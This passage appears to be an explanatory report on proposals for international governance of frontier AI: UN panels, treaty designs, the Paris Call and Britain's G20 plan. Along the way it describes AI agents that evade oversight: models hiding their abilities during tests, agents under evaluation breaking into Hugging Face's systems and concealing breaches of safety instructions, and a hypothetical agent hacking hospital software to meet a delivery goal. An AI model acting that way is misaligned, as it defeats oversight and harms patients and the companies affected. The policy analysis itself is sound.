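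The Dutch government published the call the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice. Other leaders could still endorse the statement.

Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. These countries are not necessarily opposed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. But if the signatories founded an agency alone, its inspectors would have no right to enter the leading American and Chinese laboratories. The signatories would have some leverage through trade, because they include large markets such as Germany and Canada, as well as the Netherlands, home of ASML,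 whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

Two months later Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight. He made the request at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which closed on 23 November. According to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, he said that countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Near misses can expose a fault before it hurts anyone, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of them.

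Much of the summit concerned access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, which the leaders' call also sought. Governments that prioritize access would much prefer an agency that also provided chips and training to one that offered only inspections.

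On 24 November, Guterres took the request to the Security Council, at a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He wanted countries to cooperate on these through the existing Global Dialogue and UN Scientific Panel. He also argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

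Guterres warned the Council about AI on the battlefield, about falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, and about an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. He was making the race argument, in diplomatic language, to a body in which the United States and China both hold a veto.

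The leaders only asked UN members to explore an institution, and Guterres asked for a framework with oversight but did not say who should provide it. Governments could assign oversight to a new agency, an existing organisation or a group of outside experts. They could also agree on a framework by November 2027 and leave oversight for later.

### Four designs

Several proposals describe such a body in more detail. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), a report for the Future of Life Institute, describes a treaty organisation under the UN with the widest powers. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) describes an institution to govern a single AGI in a world that has already built one. CIGI proposes a framework convention, a treaty in which states first agree on broad aims and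 then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators.

| Design | Mandate | Members | Powers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph: International AI Governance Organization | Stop unauthorised AGI development, coordinate joint research and share the benefits | States; companies and civil society also vote in the assembly | Licenses large computing centres, inspects facilities and can order shutdowns | Loss of computing access, limits on trade in AI hardware, fines and possible prosecution |
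| Bullock: Global AGI Agency | Govern the use of a single AGI | A coalition of governments and companies, backed by the UN and the engineers' association IEEE | Governs how people use the AGI | Control of access matters more than penalties, since there is only one AGI |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues: framework convention with a safety protocol | Keep worldwide AI risks within agreed limits | A core group of states at first, eventually all | Sets standards for licences, monitors compliance and runs a joint laboratory | The agency recommends measures, and a political council can apply sanctions |
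| Trager and colleagues: International AI Organization | Certify that countries regulate civilian AI to a common standard | States | Assesses national regulators | Trade barriers against countries that fail and products that contain their AI |

Christoph's organisation would match the penalty to the offence. A developer that reported late would have to draw up a corrective plan. One that failed to report heavy use of computing power would face an audit, a fine and a temporary halt to its research. One that pursued AGI in secret would lose access to computing power at once and could regain it only after 24 months of full compliance and enhanced monitoring. If a state refused to comply, the organisation would turn to the Security Council, which can impose binding measures. But any of five countries can veto those measures, including the two with the leading AI companies.

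Christoph's technical threshold also shows the risk of writing numbers into a treaty. It defines AGI partly by training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. OpenAI used more than three times as many to train GPT-3, a 2020 model that nobody regards as AGI. A threshold this low would cover many ordinary models.

CIGI's convention does not set such a number in advance. Its political council would decide how much risk the world should accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much a given system poses. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. More dangerous ones could exist only in an international laboratory, where developers would face no competitive pressure to cut corners, and nobody could build the most dangerous until safety methods improved. Cass-Beggs and colleagues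 cite nuclear power as a precedent for agreeing on a tolerable risk, since regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year.

Under this system the rules would tighten or relax with the evidence. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, national regulators could handle most of the oversight, and the joint laboratory would have little to do. If capabilities grew faster than researchers' ability to control them, even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that methods for assessing a system's risk are at an early stage, and where scientists disagree they would have the council act on the most cautious reasonable estimate. The most pessimistic credible scientists would then in effect set the rules until better tests were developed, which companies would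 have a reason to pay for.

An agency would need to do less if it certified countries, as Trager and colleagues propose. Each member would close its own market to countries that failed certification, so the Security Council would not need to vote. The threat works best against countries that need to export. If the agency refused to certify the United States, members would have to choose between breaking their own rule and doing without many of the best AI models.

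### Who would control the agency

An organisation that could shut down any AI system in the world, or that ran the only laboratory permitted to build the most powerful ones, would be worth capturing, because whoever controlled it might hold more power than any company does today. Bullock acknowledges the risk of centralising power and calls the scenario idealised. The proposed remedies are mechanisms for democratic accountability and an "Open Agency" design, which Bullock considers easier to control and inspect than a single-agent AGI.

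Christoph relies mostly on voting rules and deadlines. Countries with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, a middle group with 50 and the rest with 25. Companies and civil society would share 200. The first two groups would receive extra votes for technological contributions or for population. Important decisions would need two-thirds of all votes, and no member or coalition could use more than 40%. This cap would stop a bloc from forcing a decision through, but a bloc with 40% could still block any important decision, because the remaining votes would fall short of two-thirds. The treaty would also need to define "coalition" carefully, because any two-thirds majority is itself an alliance with more than 40%.

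In an emergency, the chair of Christoph's proposed executive council and two deputies could order a shutdown, and the full council would have to review the order within 48 hours. Nine judges would hear final appeals in other disputes, and auditors would rotate every two years to keep them from growing too close to the companies they examined. These are real limits, but a mistaken shutdown could still do serious harm within 48 hours if hospitals or banks depended on the system. Company leaders would also sit on the executive council, which would make it harder for the organisation to act against their firms.

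The CIGI design divides the work among the council, the commission, the agency, the laboratory and an adjudicator for disputes. But the council would set the risk limits, choose the laboratory's priorities, decide on enforcement and amend the protocol, so a group of states that dominated it would control most of the important decisions. Any restriction would have to be proportionate to the risk, intrude as little as possible on national sovereignty, and minimise harm to innovation, privacy and liberty.

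Trager and colleagues' plan gives its agency the least power, with no laboratory and no authority to switch anything off. Power would lie with the countries that have the largest markets. A poor country that failed certification could lose much of its trade in AI products, while a rich one could more easily ignore the result.

Advocates also reply that AI has already concentrated power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a few people in a handful of companies now make choices that may affect everyone, and Guterres made a similar complaint to the Security Council. An agency answerable to many governments could be more legitimate than these companies. But companies compete, and governments can play them off against one another, whereas a single international laboratory would have no rival to expose its mistakes. The objection about concentrated power is serious for a joint laboratory or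 a worldwide off switch, but much weaker for an agency that sets standards, inspects and publishes its findings.

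## The case for science and dialogue first

Some experts think that governments do not yet know enough about AI to write good rules for inspectors to enforce. They would begin with a scientific panel that all countries can trust and regular talks open to every government, and decide later whether the world needs an agency. The UN has taken roughly this course since 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) defends it most fully. It is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that Guterres had promised the Security Council in July 2023.

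### Why evidence might have to come first

The group's 39 members studied how governments had handled aviation, climate change, nuclear power and the financing of terrorism. They concluded that governments need a shared understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy on it. They cited the IPCC, whose reports gave climate negotiators a shared set of findings to argue from. If one government believes that an AI model could help an amateur make a pathogen and another thinks the danger is exaggerated, the second will probably see any proposed limit as an attempt to hold back its industry. An agency founded during that dispute would probably end up with a vague mandate or few members.

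Climate policy supports this argument only in part. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, four years after they set up the IPCC. Better evidence makes a problem harder to deny, but governments can still disagree about who should pay to solve it. After three decades of shared findings, they have not agreed on who should cut emissions and how fast.

An early agency might also enforce the wrong rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) (the UN Scientific Panel) describes current tests of AI models as unreliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and some models can tell when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do. Tests also go out of date. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. If governments had written a fixed list of tests into a treaty in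 2024, inspectors might now be using tests that every leading model passes. They might also be testing models in isolation, while the panel's experts now want evaluators to examine the whole system, including the tools a model can use and the people who use it.

This is a good reason to keep tests out of treaties, but a weaker reason not to have an agency, because its staff could update the tests.

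### Countries outside the main initiatives

Supporters of dialogue also ask who would write an early agency's rules. The High-level Advisory Body checked which of the UN's 193 members had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

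| UN regional group | Countries | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The seven countries are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States). Only G7 ministers sign a G7 statement, so no other country could have had a full score. The figure of 118 is more informative, because a country needed to join only one initiative to stay out of that group. The count omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, so the 118 countries had some part in discussions elsewhere.

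If the most active countries had founded an agency in 2024, most African and Asian governments would have received rules they had not helped to write. The Advisory Body's members thought this unfair and impractical. They believed rules had to apply worldwide to prevent countries from competing by lowering their standards, and to deal with incidents whose causes lie in several countries.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

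The group's terms of reference invited it to recommend functions, a form and a timetable for a new international agency. After holding 18 detailed consultations with more than 500 experts and reading over 250 written submissions, it instead recommended seven measures: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange where standards bodies could compare their work, a network of training centres, a global fund for countries short of computing power and data, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

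The High-level Advisory Body said it left out the agency mainly because nobody had yet made the case for one that could monitor, verify and enforce, and because few governments wanted to pay for an expensive new organisation. Its members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

The members also doubted the usual models. They saw limits to the nuclear comparison, as the Stimson paper did, and added that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons would probably be neither. Aviation and shipping have successful international agencies, but their civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, unlike those of general-purpose AI. The members were more hopeful about looser arrangements such as the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review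 one another's performance, and countries that do badly suffer in reputation.

Governments lacked interest in 2024, but that had begun to change by the time of the leaders' call in September 2026.

The members also described conditions that might justify an agency in future: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The group warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear, so it wanted the scientific panel to keep watch. But the group offered no test for deciding when any of these conditions had been met, and left that decision to governments.

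### How governments narrowed the plan

On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They decided in the compact to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Negotiating the details in New York took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

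Negotiators excluded military AI in stages over successive drafts of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The second draft, from June 2025, used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. The third draft, dated 24 June, stated that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI, which might still have let the panel's experts study a military question that arose in their work. The fourth draft, dated 17 July, ruled this out by limiting the activities of both the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and governments kept this limit in the final text.

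The UN General Assembly adopted that text on 26 August 2025 as resolution A/RES/79/325, without a vote. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), took the consensus as a sign of broad international support. By the following February the consensus was gone, and the Assembly had to vote to confirm the panel's members.

Governments had also reduced the Advisory Body's modest plan in other ways. The policy dialogue would meet once a year for up to two days, instead of twice a year. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to voluntarily share serious AI incidents there when their own agencies could not handle them, but the resolution does not mention incidents. It had also suggested that the panel commission research into what conditions might justify an agency, but under the resolution the panel synthesises and analyses existing research.

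### The terms of the panel and the Dialogue

The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Company employees may serve, but every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and keep doing so after appointment. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

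The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must give governments one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The co-chairs answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives the panel no right to demand information from companies or governments. The Secretariat supports the panel from existing resources, and donors may contribute if they do so publicly.

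The Global Dialogue is open to companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments. Its agenda covers safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. It meets alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs write a summary, the only document it has to produce. Governments therefore have no text to negotiate, which probably made them more willing to attend.

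The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. They must do this before governments review the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue, change or end the terms of both bodies.

### Forty experts and their first report

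The 40 members come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa, where 48 of 54 countries had joined none of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and a tenth of the seats, two each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned of AI's dangers, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, helped pay for the work.

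The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. This speed gave governments a common document before the first Dialogue opened five days later. But three months left little time for outside consultation, which the members plan to widen for later reports.

The UN Scientific Panel's broadest finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the skills to assess a frontier model. The panel also reported that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)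 quotes a statement by Bengio that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Other findings concern harm that AI already causes. In Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". Because of another error, patients were told they had received "intravenous insecticides" instead of antibiotics. Few people at the companies that build AI models would notice such mistakes, which is a good reason to recruit experts from every region.

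The panel could not say how AI will change employment overall. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. Nor could the panel say how much AI helps people outside government to make biological weapons. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found little evidence of how well any of them work. Advocates of waiting can cite this lack of evidence, because nobody yet knows which existing rules an agency should copy. Their opponents can reply that governments learn whether rules work by trying them.

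Eryk Salvaggio objects to the report's definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he traces official definitions since 2019 and argues that the panel's version obscures the people who design and train AI more than earlier ones did. He fears that laws based on it will do the same. He also acknowledges that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. The definition would matter most if a legislature copied it without that passage.

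### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. According to the panel's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI system had a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. Stopping the breach did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel's experts suggested that countries may now have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem, and not only as something for companies to manage.

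Two years earlier, the Advisory Body had named the prospect of uncontrollable AI as a possible reason to create an agency. The brief seems to describe that prospect, although the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel's mandate does not let it prescribe policy, so the UN's experts can report that a condition for an agency may have been met but cannot recommend that governments create one.

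Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute the panel's reading of the case. They argue that the brief treats a company's oversight failure as a technical mystery and neglects a familiar remedy, corporate liability. They also criticise the panel as opaque. Virginia Dignum served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so she is not an opponent of the whole idea.

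The objection is partly fair. The panel reported that OpenAI's case involved neglect of basic cybersecurity, and called this the immediate lesson. But it put more weight on the possibility that current training methods produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Courts and regulators could punish a careless company under ordinary law. But if the training methods are at fault, even a careful company could have the same accident, which strengthens the case for common international rules.

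### What happened in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants called for an inclusive system of global AI governance, more help for countries with little access to the technology, and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The meeting did not set a standard for frontier AI or found an institution, and governments had given it no power to do either.

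The Dialogue also did not produce agreement on the main questions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (September 2026) found governments and companies still divided about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. One meeting could hardly have changed that. The Dialogue's achievement so far is to give countries outside the earlier initiatives a regular place to discuss AI with the countries that lead in it.

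The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the new co-chairs use the panel's findings to guide their consultations with governments. This would bring the UN's work on AI closer to its approach to climate change, in which scientists report and governments then negotiate. Any common understandings would still only feed into the later review of the Compact.

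### How much of the 2023 panel exists

The UN Scientific Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel (ICAIP) that the Stimson Center and its partners proposed in 2023, but it covers a narrower subject and has different duties.

| Feature | Proposed ICAIP | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Research scientists and innovators from industry, with no number given | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two per nationality or employer |
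| Selection | Left to the UN's advisory board to work out | Open call, the Secretary-General's list, then appointment by the General Assembly |
| Conflicts of interest | Not addressed | Disclosure before and after appointment |
| Subject | AI and other digital technologies, such as blockchain, quantum computing and cloud security | AI |
| Military questions | Technical advice on autonomous weapons | Excluded |
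| Output | Comprehensive reports and quick answers to policymakers | One report a year, and briefs on subjects the panel chooses |
| Governments' part in the findings | None stated | No power of approval |
| Main audience | The proposed agency and governments | The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly |

As a source of independent science, the UN's panel fulfils most of the 2023 proposal and improves on it with rules on geography and conflicts of interest. The loss of "cyber" has mattered less than might be expected from the table. The first brief was about a break-in to a company's computers, and the panel has listed quantum technology as a possible subject for later briefs. The first brief appeared within a few months of the incident, which is fast for an international body.

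The military exclusion is a more serious gap. The same model may find weaknesses in a bank's software or an army's, but the panel can assess only the first use. Its experts have concluded that even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology falls outside their mandate when it concerns the military. Governments therefore can't get neutral advice on autonomous weapons from the panel, although the ICAIP was meant to provide it.

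The ICAIP would also have given technical support to an agency that monitored companies. Governments have built most of the scientific part of the 2023 plan but none of the monitoring part. If the UN's experts find a dangerous weakness in a model, they can describe it in a brief and present it to diplomats, but no international staff will ask the company what it has done about it.

### Does talking delay action?

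The panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may decide too late if they wait for it. Its report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would be able to complete such tasks roughly three to six times as long by the second Dialogue, ten months after the first.

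The Geneva Dialogue also showed that discussion alone can miss incidents. It opened 18 days after the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia, which the Australian government had not yet discovered. The Advisory Body had proposed that governments voluntarily share information about incidents, but Australia could not have shared one it did not know about. Nobody at the Dialogue could oblige OpenAI to report the intrusion.

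Yet few governments wanted an agency in 2024, so the talks did not take the place of one they were otherwise ready to create. The resolution does not stop any country from acting sooner, and the leaders' call for a new institution came less than three months after Geneva. The panel's work may even have helped supporters of such an institution, who can now cite experts from 37 countries on the danger of losing control. Guterres has also treated the science as a reason to act. He told governments not to wait when the preliminary report appeared, according to UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026), and in November he asked for a framework within a year.

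Some people involved in the talks also think the time for preparation is over. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's discussion of safe and secure AI, argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists.

How long governments should wait depends on the rule. Before banning models above some level of capability, they need good evidence about where the danger begins, because a mistake could block useful technology or permit a disaster. They need much less evidence to require reports of serious incidents, and those reports would supply some of the evidence that the panel lacks. Governments could agree on a reporting duty before the 2027 review and leave the harder question of capability limits until the experts know more.

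## The case for several bodies and smaller coalitions

One organisation or group of countries could require incident reporting while another limits what AI models may do. Some experts would divide the work among several bodies, most of which already exist, because they think AI raises too many different problems for one agency. Others care more about speed and want willing governments to make agreements without waiting for the rest of the UN.

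### Several institutions with no head

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way. Governments negotiate under the UN climate convention, the IPCC reviews the science, and the Green Climate Fund pays for projects in poorer countries. Development banks, networks of cities and the G20 run their own climate programmes.

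*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from March 2024, predicts a similar arrangement for AI and gives three reasons to welcome it. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, and with separate bodies a dispute over military AI need not delay scientific work. They can also choose different members for different tasks. Every country might help write ethical principles, for example, while only the few that make advanced chips would need to discuss how to track the chips. Finally, governments can start with non-binding agreements instead of treaties, which take years to negotiate and ratify and will be impossible for many AI issues in the near future.

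The Carnegie paper also concluded that the search for a single institution had faded within a year of OpenAI's founders calling for one. That conclusion was premature, since a group of national leaders revived the idea in their September 2026 call.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay for the Yale Journal of International Affairs, Ryan Nabil makes a narrower case against an agency with a broad mandate. He gives three examples of problems that have little in common: autonomous weapons, facial recognition in countries with poor human rights records, and the shortage of AI capabilities in developing countries. These fall under arms control, human rights and development respectively, and each field has its own experts and institutions. Nabil proposes that UN agencies start AI programmes within their own fields.

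He also doubts that governments could agree on a broad mandate when they struggle to agree on narrow questions. In late 2023 the UN General Assembly voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was non-binding and mainly stressed the need to understand the problem. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. The resolution still passed easily, so the vote mainly shows reluctance among a few military powers, whose consent would matter most for any real limit on weapons.

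Nabil's argument works well against a single agency for all AI issues, but most of the detailed proposals are less ambitious. Trager and colleagues would confine their agency to civilian AI, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give theirs a protocol on the gravest risks. Nabil's separate objection to these designs is that governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous but still dispute the long-term risks of AI. He accepts that some problems may eventually require new institutions.

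### What existing bodies could do

Five existing bodies or groups could take on parts of the work.

| Body | Work relevant to AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | A UN agency that writes technical standards for communications networks, and increasingly for AI | Countries and companies may ignore its standards |
| UNESCO | The UN agency for education, science and culture, with a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI | The recommendation is non-binding |
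| OECD | Publishes principles for AI and compares national policies | Most members are rich countries |
| ISO and IEC | Two standards organisations that jointly publish technical standards for AI | Companies follow them only if a law, a customer or their own interest gives them a reason |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Compares methods for testing advanced models | Few members, and limited access to unreleased models |

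Nabil wants the ITU to have a larger role in setting AI standards. Nearly every country is a member, but the Carnegie paper notes that its leadership elections have become increasingly contentious. Moving the work to an established organisation does not remove the rivalry between its member powers.

All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. The United States was not a member at the time, and it did not adopt the text after rejoining in 2023. The OECD has a smaller membership of countries with similar economies, which makes agreement easier. Nabil suggests that the UN could copy the OECD's method of writing voluntary principles and frameworks, which would help governments with too few experts to write their own.

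The technical standards bodies do more detailed work. In 2023, ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, including who is responsible for a system and how staff assess its risks. Auditors can certify a company against it. But a company with excellent procedures could still build a model that governments consider too dangerous to release, and a standards committee has no authority to decide whether it may be released.

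The safety institutes, government offices such as Britain's AI Security Institute whose researchers test advanced models, come closest to supplying an agency's technical staff. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union formed a network of them in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, their staff can compare methods and find out why. But each institute answers to its own government, and the network has no right of its own to enter a company or see an unreleased model.

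Under a divided system, standards bodies could write the test methods, the institutes could run the tests, and the UN Scientific Panel could interpret the results. National regulators would handle enforcement. This arrangement could start much sooner than an agency, but it would be only as strict as the regulators in the countries where the leading companies are based.

### The Paris Call

Some governments have tried to move ahead in a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, President Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of frontier AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

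Governments have published different lists of who signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups. The copy on Government.nl, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the statement was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra countries but not the missing company.

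In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian copy leaves out verification.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers would disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and which risks are known. Governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also recognised a need for clearer laws on who is liable when large-scale harm crosses borders.

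Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. However, the Call sets no deadlines. The signatories saw value in promptly sharing information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The companies' signatures may matter more than those of some governments. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. Three of the most important American developers did. A coalition can therefore obtain promises from American companies without the US government's agreement, though it cannot enforce them in American courts. Google and Meta stayed out, and no Chinese developer signed.

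### Britain's G20 plan

Britain wants an agreement that includes the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Both belong to the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he presented Britain as an "honest broker".

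On 30 November, Burnham gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the 2027 summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
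- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The compact has not yet been agreed, and a year of negotiation lies ahead.

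American opposition is the most obvious obstacle. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The four guardrails do not require a new body, so Britain could drop the idea of one and still seek agreement on the guardrails. But *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes the British plan as a push for global rules that President Trump rejects, which suggests the disagreement goes beyond institutions. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's report, also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as difficulties.

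Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or weaken it until it meant little.

If that happened, Britain could still work with "middle powers", countries that have influence but cannot match American or Chinese AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see a need to cooperate. They might also build AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a proposal for mid-sized economies to do this. The group behind it, which includes Yoshua Bengio, warns that countries with neither their own advanced models nor the hardware to train them will have to choose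 between dependence and weakness. Building a shared model would give such countries more bargaining power than issuing a joint declaration, but it would cost far more.

Britain is putting an international agreement on AI ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have spent a year without domestic rules it could have passed alone.

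### One incident in ten countries

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent built on a model from an American developer that has signed the Paris Call. The company tells the agent to speed up deliveries. The agent breaks into software that hospitals in ten countries use to order medicines, and changes the orders. Wards start to run short of drugs. The countries are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Sierra Leone, Brazil, Bangladesh and Zambia.

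Under the present divided system, the hospitals would probably notice first. They would report a fault or a cyberattack because they would not know an AI agent was involved. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass, would require essential services such as health to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, so France and Germany might hear from that office once the developer understood what had happened.

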